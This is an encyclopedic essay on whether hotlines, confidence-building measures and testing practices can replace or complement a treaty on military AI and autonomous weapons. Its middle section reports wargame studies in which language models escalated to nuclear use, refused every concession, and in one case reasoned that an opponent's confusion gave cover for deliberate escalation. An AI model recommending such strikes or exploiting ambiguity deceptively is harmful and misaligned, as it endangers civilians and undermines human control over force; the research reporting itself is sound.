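# Risk-Reduction Measures as an Alternative to Formal Regulation of Military AI

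## What risk-reduction measures are and how they differ from formal regulation

A risk-reduction measure is a step that makes accidents, misreading or unwanted escalation between armed forces less likely, without necessarily limiting which weapons a state may have. Examples include crisis hotlines, advance notice of exercises and agreed rules for warships that meet at sea. Formal regulation means legally binding international rules, usually a treaty or a protocol to a treaty, that prohibit or restrict weapons or their use. States have long used both for older weapons, but they disagree about which suits military artificial intelligence (AI). Since talks on autonomous weapons opened at the United Nations in 2014, most of the public argument has been about a treaty. A smaller group of researchers and officials thinks that hotlines, notifications, testing practices and political statements would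 reduce the worst dangers more than a treaty would, or at least sooner.

### The military uses of AI

Most military AI is not a weapon. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists uses in logistics, checks on units' mission readiness, mission planning, navigation, target identification and the fast processing of battlefield data. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) dates the large powers' turn to military AI to 2017. In April of that year the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, a team to speed its adoption of machine learning, and in July China published a national plan for AI.

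An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Russell (2022) reported that more than a dozen countries were working on highly capable versions and that some such weapons had already reached the battlefield. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets, assessments or courses of action to a human who decides. The distinction is harder to draw in war. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* cites early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto a soldier's face and then fires, which is autonomy in the strict sense. It also describes the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza to find and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before, with the software informing a chain of human decisions.

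Specialists worry most about two other uses of military AI, early warning and nuclear command. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that commanders short of time may rely on an AI recommendation instead of waiting for a full analysis. It ranks AI inside nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk.

This variety complicates drafting rules. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a discrete object like a missile or a submarine. Those who want regulation therefore tend to narrow the subject first. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan and Badman, 2025), for example, covers only lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. This narrower scope makes a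 rule easier to write, but it leaves out logistics software, most planning tools and much of early warning. Puscas concludes that the UN talks on autonomous weapons cannot cover the full range of military AI risks, whatever document they produce.

### Where confidence-building measures came from

Two states can end up in a war that neither planned. Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned incident, such as when a drone strays across a border during a period of tension and the neighbour responds with force. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw, such as a military exercise that looks like preparation for an attack. Cold War governments worried about both and first tried to address them in much larger negotiations.

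The official history that accompanies the US–Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on the first hotline records slow progress towards an agreement. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954. Experts met in Geneva in 1958 but reached no conclusive results. In 1961 the United States suggested advance notice of military movements, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and a commission to study risks such as "failure of communication". By the summer of 1962 both sides had included better communications between heads of government in their draft treaties on general and complete disarmament. The idea then stalled because the Soviet government would not separate it from the rest of its programme.

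The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed the negotiations. Official messages between Washington and Moscow usually took about six hours to arrive. Washington needed nearly twelve to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first long settlement offer, and a tougher one arrived before the Americans had finished their reply. That December, the United States told the disarmament conference in Geneva that measures against accidental war could be adopted as a group or separately. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed the hotline memorandum, which provided for teleprinters in both capitals, a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a back-up radio link through Tangier. Neither side gave up weapons or admitted inspectors. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a "first step" and hoped that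 "more encompassing measures" would follow.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory in 1960, shortly before the hotline, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that *Daedalus* later reprinted (Schelling, 2005). He argued that a Soviet gain was not always an American loss, because both superpowers could lose from the same event. Each had an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, since that advantage made war more likely even when both sides had it. Each also wanted to avoid a false alarm or loss of control that might start a war nobody had decided on. None of this required the two sides to trust each other, and Schelling suspected that pretending to would get in the way, because they had to admit their distrust before they could see exactly where their interests overlapped.

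This broke with disarmament. Schelling took nuclear deterrence as given and asked how to make it less prone to accidents. The answer might be fewer weapons, more weapons, different weapons, or "arrangements superimposed on existing armaments". He and Morton Halperin turned the idea into a book in 1961. Michael Krepon quotes the book in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) and gives its first aim as "the avoidance of war that neither side wants".

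Schelling also saw a problem with small steps that their advocates sometimes overlook. In a large package of measures, one side's advantage on one item can offset the other side's advantage on another. If the measures are negotiated separately, each may favour one side too obviously to be negotiable. The hotline avoided this problem because it was almost perfectly symmetrical. A rule about autonomous submarines would be asymmetrical if one navy had many and the other had few.

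The phrase "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language, Puscas writes, at the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security, where 35 states agreed to exchange information about military activities, notify one another of them and admit observers. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a risk-reduction measure between states that distrust each other, based on shared information, notification, observation or agreed conduct. A government can adopt a CBM alone or agree on one with one or more others. States have since extended CBMs to outer space and cyber operations. Puscas acknowledges that governments apply CBMs selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them after a change of leadership at home. CBMs also do not resolve the causes of a conflict.

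Not every risk-reduction measure is a CBM. Test and evaluation, the procedures a military uses to check that a system works as intended before and during use, can prevent an accident even if no foreign government knows about the tests. It becomes a CBM when a state tells its rivals how it tests. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) covers many such domestic tools, including procurement contracts, doctrine and operating procedures. A defence ministry that refuses to buy a system without adversarial testing sets a rule for its suppliers without having to negotiate with other states.

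### Legal force and content

Whether an agreement is legally binding is a separate question from what it covers. People debating military AI often conflate the two, equating treaties with bans and voluntary agreements with confidence-building.

According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), states can restrain themselves through treaties, customary law that grows out of practice, documents with no legal force, or tacit understandings. An informal instrument is a declaration, code, memorandum or understanding that is at most politically binding and needs no ratification. A government that breaks one violates no law, though it may damage its reputation or provoke its rival into doing the same.

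In content, an agreement can limit weapons by forbidding or capping what states build, test, hold or use, or it can leave arsenals alone and set out how forces should behave and communicate. The second type includes rules of the road, which are agreed conduct for military ships, aircraft or vehicles that meet outside war. Péczeli (2024) favors this type for emerging technologies generally, arguing that arms control should manage competition in them rather than try to limit their development.

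The two matters vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | Limits on weapons or their use | Rules of conduct and communication |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | The ban on permanently blinding lasers | The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 |
| **Not legally binding** | The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 | The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea of 2014 |

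The top-left cell is formal regulation in the usual sense. The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the consensus-based UN framework in which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The bottom-right cell is what most people picture when they hear of an informal alternative. The 2014 code gives navies common signals and procedures for chance meetings but does not legally bind them. The confusion comes from the other two cells.

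The favourite precedent for the informal approach is itself a formal agreement. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating near each other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two of the best-known advocates of confidence-building measures for military AI, used it as the model for their proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It didn't limit either country's fleet, but it was legally binding. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972) is number 7379 in the official US series of treaties and other international acts, and the agreement entered into force on the day it was signed, 25 May 1972. The text that set up the hotline is called a "memorandum of understanding", but the State Department's *Direct communications link* (1963) is also in that series, as number 5362.

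The nuclear test moratorium, by contrast, limited weapons development without having any legal force. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing for some time with no signed agreement and no inspection. He thought each side held back largely because it expected the other to resume if it did. The arrangement was fragile, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

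In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is political and contains no means of enforcement, but unlike a hotline, it promises a limit on what either military may hand to a machine. Founders Pledge notes that the same position entered US law a few weeks later, which made it binding within the United States. Broader informal documents also combine limits with good practice. They include the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023 and the texts from the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits.

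Informal texts may also rely on formal ones, so a gap in a treaty can carry over into a voluntary code. A 2014 US–China memorandum on encounters at sea defines "military vessel" by reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty, and to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Participants at a workshop on uncrewed systems traced these references, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that the definition seems to exclude uncrewed vessels.

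Legal force is also distinct from verification, the means by which one state checks that another keeps to an agreement. The laser ban is binding but has no inspectors. A hotline needs hardly any checking because each side soon learns whether the other answers. CNAS observes that states can sometimes rely on their own intelligence services instead of formal inspections. The distinction matters for AI because much of what a treaty would restrict is software, and an observer cannot tell from a distance whether a person or a program is flying a drone.

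### Three meanings of "alternative"

Calling risk-reduction measures an alternative to a treaty may mean that they should substitute for one. On this view, diplomats and funders should put their effort into confidence-building measures (CBMs) instead of a ban. This strong claim holds only if a treaty is out of reach, or would be useless without the major military powers, and if the informal measures can address the most important dangers.

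Others see risk-reduction measures as a stopgap until a treaty becomes possible. Persi Paoli and Afina say that the geopolitical situation makes new treaties difficult while the technology continues to spread, and they ask what states can do in the meantime. The situation has not eased since. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts that the US National Security Strategy of 2025 promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon followed it in January 2026 with a strategy to accelerate military AI. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise offers CBMs as a way forward for deadlocked talks. CNAS hopes that small steps now will lay the groundwork for later arms control, much as Kennedy hoped in 1963. The obvious weakness of a stopgap is that states can grow comfortable with it and stop seeking a treaty.

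The third meaning, a complement to regulation, is the most common among UN researchers. Puscas writes that CBMs "cannot replace arms control treaties or other binding instruments"; they handle risks that a treaty would miss. Fujimoto (2026) treats CBMs, verification and the line between permitted and prohibited uses together when drawing lessons for military AI from the control of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks have always covered more than a ban. CBMs were on their timetables in 2023 and 2024, according to UNIDIR (2024). The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, quoted in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, is to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", together with "other possible measures". States could fulfil that mandate with a protocol, a declaration or a combination of the two.

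Confidence-building measures (CBMs) can be seen as a complement to a treaty, a stopgap until one is agreed, or a substitute for one, and each view requires different evidence. If CBMs are only a complement, it is enough to show that they prevent some accidents. If they are a stopgap, there must also be evidence that they do not delay the treaty. If they are a substitute, they must work well enough that the lack of a treaty is no great loss, and few authors have been willing to make that claim outright.

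### Ruhl's case for a substitute

Christian Ruhl wrote *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022) for Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors on where their money will do most good. He argued that donors were neglecting the subject even though "killer robots" filled the press. The largest organisations, he said, worked on humanitarian questions, and the few people who studied other dangers had little funding. He also argued that a treaty ban, the remedy with the most advocates, was not the most tractable one.

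Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* gives donors two principles in its summary. The first is to prioritize strategic risks, meaning those that change the likelihood of war between great powers, nuclear war, or disaster from much more advanced AI. Ruhl has in mind faster decisions, automation bias (the habit of deferring to a machine's output), accidents in complex systems, and competition that pushes safety aside. The second is to start with the states most likely to build and use autonomous systems, perhaps through bilateral talks, before seeking universal membership. He therefore concludes that donors should focus "not on a legally binding ban of autonomous weapons" but on research into strategic risks and on CBMs, which he thinks have a track record of regulating militarily useful technologies.

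Ruhl advises donors on where the next grant should go, which is a weaker recommendation than telling governments to stop negotiating. A donor could accept all of this advice and still hope that the Geneva talks succeed. The argument also depends heavily on its first principle, which ranks dangers by their worst outcomes, up to billions of deaths. On that scale, a hotline that slightly lowers the chance of nuclear war matters more than a ban that protects civilians in smaller conflicts. A reader who cares most about who is accountable when a machine kills has no reason to accept this ranking.

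Founders Pledge followed the advice and granted CNAS $100,000 to study an incidents agreement for autonomous systems. A German fund it advises added the same amount. Founders Pledge also paid for unofficial dialogues on AI between Americans and Chinese, and now credits such work with preparing the Biden–Xi statement. This is a funder's account of its own grants, and the timing alone doesn't prove it. If the account is right, patient talks between two key states produced a limit on the use of AI, which is more than defenders of CBMs usually promise.

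Advocates of a treaty reject the conclusion and sometimes the second principle. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, wants a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and calls it difficult "yet imperative and feasible". Uppsala University (2026) would have willing states leave the consensus forum and write the treaty themselves, as an earlier coalition did with cluster munitions. That ban now has 111 signatories and has made using the weapons more damaging to a user's reputation. Uppsala concedes that a treaty written this way would not immediately bind the largest military powers, the states Ruhl would start with.

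## The risks of military AI, from system failure to nuclear escalation

Ruhl's argument assumes that a ban on autonomous weapons would not address the worst dangers of military AI. Horowitz and Scharre described most of these dangers in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), and researchers have since studied some of them in experiments with people and with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The evidence is stronger for some dangers than for others. Thousands of people have taken part in experiments on automation bias, but the claim that competition will lead militaries to cut testing still rests on historical analogies.

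### Failure outside the conditions of training

A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples and becomes unreliable in situations unlike those examples. This is a bigger problem in war than in most civilian uses, because conditions change quickly and examples are scarce. An early-warning system, for instance, has no large data set of nuclear attacks to learn from. Machine-learning systems can also seem more capable than they are. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of self-driving cars, which may be safer than human drivers in some settings but then crash in a situation that a person would have handled easily.

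A system can also do harm without malfunctioning. A commander who sends an autonomous vessel into disputed waters must set its responses in advance but cannot foresee every encounter. The vessel then follows its rules even when a human captain would see that they no longer make sense. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) add that an enemy may attack the software itself, and that many AI systems are opaque, which can make it harder to investigate whether a strike broke the law.

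Accidents tend to involve both machine and human error. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. The Patriot's automated tracking and its means of telling friend from foe both failed. The crews did not correct the error, partly because their established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings.

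### Automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn studied who is most likely to defer to a machine by giving an aircraft-recognition task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants saw ten aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds and with some features hidden, and had to decide whether each belonged to their own military or to an enemy. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

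How likely people were to switch after AI advice depended on how much they already knew about AI. Those with the least background had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know. Low confidence also made people more likely to switch. Participants who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

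Switching is not always an error, since some of the advice was correct, and members of the public may not behave like soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed both problems in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the predicted error rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

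The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that education can reduce automation bias, although the experiment cannot show which part of the cadets' education did so.

There are good reasons not to generalize too far from this result. The cadets sorted pictures for a small course credit and were neither exhausted nor under fire. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The task also could not detect errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm.

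Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, failing to act on correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That measure is crude because it cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling operators to distrust their machines is therefore not a solution. Better software alone is not enough either, because they also cite a review which found that people wrongly deferred more often to a consistently accurate aid than to an erratic one.

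### Combat faster than people can decide

Some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans "hyperwar", for the point at which combat moves too fast for people to direct it. If one side's machines react in seconds, the other side loses by waiting for human approval, so each has a reason to remove the human even if both would rather not. A friendly-fire accident or a stray strike could then set off a chain of retaliation before officers had time to explain it or any political leader heard of it.

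Stopping the fighting could also be hard. Militaries want autonomous systems partly because they keep working without a radio link, but without that link a government cannot recall them. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet reached them.

So far, military AI has sped up human decisions rather than replaced them. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, helps American forces find and select targets. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in one US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the US–Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United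 States attack thousands of targets quickly. People still made the decisions, but someone who has to approve many more recommendations in a day has less time to question each one, and automation bias is most likely to do damage under that time pressure. Militaries could therefore lose much of the benefit of human judgment without building a fully autonomous force.

### Machines meeting machines

Rival forces already encounter each other in the South China Sea, along the India–China border and in other contested places, and drones have been involved in several escalating incidents. When a crewed aircraft behaves aggressively, the other side has to ask whether the pilot had orders, and if the aircraft is autonomous, the other side must also consider whether anyone intended the act. A government could mistake a software fault for a deliberate show of resolve and retaliate. Even a nonlethal act,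 such as crossing a border, may be enough to provoke this response.

Two automated systems can also react to each other in ways that neither side's engineers expected. Horowitz and Scharre support this mainly by comparison with financial markets, where even simple trading algorithms have produced unexpected spirals. The analogy is reasonable, except that a stock exchange can halt trading and no neutral party has similar power over two opposing navies.

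A wargame in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives a partial illustration. Language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, informing only the player whose move it had changed. At least one of these accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. In several games, the written reasoning of the model whose move had been changed treated the other side's confusion as useful cover for a real escalation. Human leaders might explain themselves sooner, but they would face the same uncertainty.

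### Pressure to shorten testing

Testing takes time, and a military that expects its rival to field a system first may decide to skip some of it. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with poorly tested systems that neither would have fielded without the competition. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. Rivals do not normally see each other's test results, so the fear of fielding second can lead them to skip tests even if neither has done so yet.

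Some historical cases suggest that competition can lead militaries and companies to rush new technology. It may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Commercial rivalry appears to have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. However, none of these cases shows a military cutting short its tests of an AI system for fear of a rival. Armed forces also have a strong interest in weapons that work, and procurement offices responsible for checking that they do.

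In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre considered talk of an AI arms race overblown and military spending on AI modest. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy to accelerate military AI makes that view harder to defend, although moving faster does not by itself prove that anyone is testing less. If testing does suffer, the other risks grow, because engineers will have found fewer of the conditions in which a system fails, and operators who have learned to trust tested systems will be relying on less thorough tests.

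### AI in nuclear early warning and command

Nuclear early warning combines several of these problems. An AI system has almost no real attacks to learn from, the officers who read its output have little time, and older warning systems without AI have already produced false alarms. An officer who defers to a false alert could start a nuclear war by accident.

AI can also enter nuclear decisions less directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect all the services' command networks, with AI sorting and analysing incoming information for commanders. One of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and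 North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still let a language model write the assessment its leader reads or list the options. Several researchers have therefore examined what language models recommend in a crisis.

In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and in 95% of them at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The models could choose from eight forms of concession, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those cases random accidents built into the program had escalated GPT-5.2's move to that level.

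Jensen and colleagues got very different results. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap is probably due to the rules. Payne's models faced an opponent and could win or lose, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered one multiple-choice question with no consequences.

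*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the set-up of a test can affect its outcome. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country against a rival with no nuclear weapons, in a game where launching always guaranteed victory. Most of them launched in nearly every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant, launching in 40% of runs in a scenario where its side was already winning. That figure rose to 93% when the model was also told to reason in English, and fell to 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese instead. Because Touchent made launching the winning move, the high launch rates are weak evidence about a real crisis. The swing of more than 50 points is more important, because the language a model reasons in should not determine whether it recommends destroying a country.

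The same sensitivity can work in favour of restraint. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported that all five models in their wargame tended to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of that experiment with one small model. Lowering the setting that controls the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. A short instruction to consider de-escalation before acting cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature, but one model and ten runs per condition are thin evidence for that. Their conclusion also assumes that the people who write the instructions want restraint, and a staff under orders to win may write different ones.

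### What a simulation can and cannot show

These percentages are not probabilities of nuclear war, because the crises were artificial, newer models have already replaced the ones tested, and no human officer decided whether to act on the models' recommendations. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether a rate of nuclear threats between 8% and 22% is high. In an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 national security experts played through a fictional US–China crisis, and language models simulated the same teams. The simulated players' choices did not differ significantly even when the instructions described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which counts against using such simulations to predict what human leaders would do.

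Simulations are better at exposing unreliability. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a problem for a commander who asks once and acts on the reply, and it is evident without a human baseline. Consistency alone would not be enough, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

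The automation-bias experiments tested people outside a crisis, and most of the wargames simulated crises without human players. None of them tested whether a frightened leader would follow a model's bad advice, which the nuclear risk depends on. Jensen and colleagues identify this as a question for future research.

### Which premises of 2021 still hold

Current language models can understand broad guidance. Horowitz and Scharre had argued that even the most advanced AI had "no ability to understand broad guidance", whereas a human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Payne's models received only verbal descriptions of their options, with no numbers or ranking, and still worked out which were more severe. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its policy of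 not using nuclear weapons first. Military designers now assume that models have this ability. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) sets out a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent breaks a request into tasks for specialised AI agents, and a human must approve anything that could affect operations or weapons. Because the system is a design, the paper shows what engineers expect of these models but not how well they would perform.

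Language models now have more difficulty weighing the parts of an instruction reliably than understanding it. In one of Payne's games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and limited to military targets. Its wording plainly reflected the value of restraint, but it still escalated when the alternative was losing. Understanding remains a problem for many weapons. A drone that recognises vehicles but carries no language model understands a commander's intent no better than it did in 2021.

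Two other premises have held up poorly. Horowitz and Scharre thought AI could become a nearly perfect strategist, free of human emotion and bias, but Payne's models made recognisably human errors. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly predicted more restraint from its opponents than they showed. Horowitz and Scharre also expected military use of AI to remain "limited and incremental" in the near term, a description that hardly fits its use in the American campaign against Iran.

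Their point about brittleness still holds in a new form, since a deadline or a change of language can now reverse a system's recommendation. Data on nuclear attacks is still scarce. Radio links can still fail and states can still doubt a rival's intent, because neither problem depended on how capable the machine was. More flexible machines may even deepen those doubts, since an observer will find it harder to tell whether a machine was acting on its own or following an order.

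### How much a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover

Civilians may also die because a weapon or targeting system misidentifies them. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that the technology may spread to armed groups. It may also spread to smaller wars that draw in larger powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates its spread to such wars as "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of a great-power war, but allows that AI could also help manage crises and that the deniability of proxy forces may limit escalation.

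As the table shows, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would address only some of the risks. It would miss nearly all those that arise when a human makes decisions based on a machine's advice, including the most likely route to a nuclear disaster. It would at least partly address most of the others, so the two approaches overlap more than the phrase "strategic risks" implies. A treaty worded to require meaningful human control over every use of force, as Sauer proposes, could also cover an officer who approves targets without checking them.

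| Origin | Risk | Would a treaty on autonomous weapons cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one military | Failure outside the conditions of training | Partly: it would cover autonomous weapons, but not warning or planning software |
| Inside one military | Automation bias | Mostly not, because a human makes the final decision |
| Between rival forces | Combat faster than people can decide | Partly: it could keep humans in the decision to attack, but not slow the advice they receive |
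| Between rival forces | Machines meeting machines in contested areas | Partly: armed systems, but not unarmed drones or vessels |
| Between rival forces | Pressure to shorten testing | Indirectly: a ban would remove the reason to race for the banned weapons only |
| Between rival forces | AI in nuclear early warning and command | Mostly not, unless a system could launch without a human order |
| Against civilians | Wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon | Yes, this is a central purpose of such a treaty |
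| Against civilians | Wrongful attack on the advice of a decision-support system | Not unless the treaty set a standard for human control |
| Through spread to others | Armed groups or more states acquire autonomous weapons | Partly: it could restrict transfers by its members, but not the spread of civilian drones and software |

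## The argument that a binding treaty would not work

Those who prefer risk-reduction measures often argue that a treaty would leave gaps and would fail even where it applied. The American and Russian governments have made parts of this argument in Geneva, and arms control scholars have made others. The argument rests on five premises.

1. No agreed definition separates autonomous weapons from automated ones, so a treaty could not say what it restricts.
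2. States could not verify compliance, because autonomy is software and looks like remote control from outside.
3. The weapons are too useful for armed forces to give up.
4. The states that matter most will not consent.
5. Law made now will not fit the technology later.

If the second or the fourth of these five points held without qualification, it alone would seriously weaken the case for a treaty.

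### Premise 1: no agreed definition

There is no clear technical line between automated and autonomous weapons. The American Phalanx gun, which has defended warships against incoming missiles since 1980, finds targets by radar and fires without waiting for a person once the crew has switched it on. That makes it autonomous by the usual definition, but many officers would still call it automated because it follows fixed rules in a narrow task. Governments have drawn the line where it suited them. In 2018, China told the Geneva meetings that a lethal autonomous weapon was, among other things, one that nobody could stop once it had started. Few armed forces want such a weapon, so a ban on it would have restricted China very little.

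This premise weakened on 4 September 2026, when the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the body that handles the subject, agreed by consensus on a description of these weapons. According to Aurel Sari's analysis in EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the description covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the time, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

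Sari calls the result a mixed success. Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that only helps a weapon, such as a weather station supplying data to a missile battery. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target in the first attack and another in the second, so it is not always possible to list the weapon's components in advance. The word "capable" widens the description further, because a component might count just for being able to contribute.

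The wording also avoids the question of where automation ends, because it describes what a system does, whatever technology the system uses. The Phalanx seems to fall within that description. This does little harm while the text calls only for sensible precautions, but a ban with the same wording would outlaw guns that navies have relied on for decades. A ban therefore needs a second, narrower description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed two that don't depend on the line between automated and autonomous: weapons that target people, and weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict.

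Treaties have worked with less precise definitions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, never defines outer space. The argument holds only if drafting a treaty is impossible, and Premise 1 now shows only that it would be difficult.

### Premise 2: no way to verify compliance

A piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside, so an inspector would have to examine the software and how it connects to the rest of the force.

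Rivals who both build weapons often end up no safer and much poorer, so they ought to agree on restraint much more often than they do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main impediment is inspection. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that it is not cheating, but an inspector who sees that much may also learn where the forces are, what they can do and how to defeat them. If this knowledge would help the other side in a war, refusing inspection is safer, and without inspection neither side can rely on the deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those rivalries account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries.

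An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if the least access needed to detect cheating is no more than the most a state can allow without endangering itself. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) studies two features of a technology that affect these limits. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When that is hard, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is deeply integrated, an inspection exposes other secrets as well, so a state can safely allow less access.

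A treaty can still work for a technology with only one of these problems. Uranium enrichment has civilian uses, but the plants are few, large and separate from most of a country's other military work, so inspectors can monitor them without visiting its missile bases. Military AI has both problems. Hospitals and targeting staffs use the same chips and often the same models, and inspecting the military systems could expose other military work. Autonomy adds a further difficulty, because inspectors would have to distinguish between two military uses of the same machine, and a software update could change its use the day after they left.

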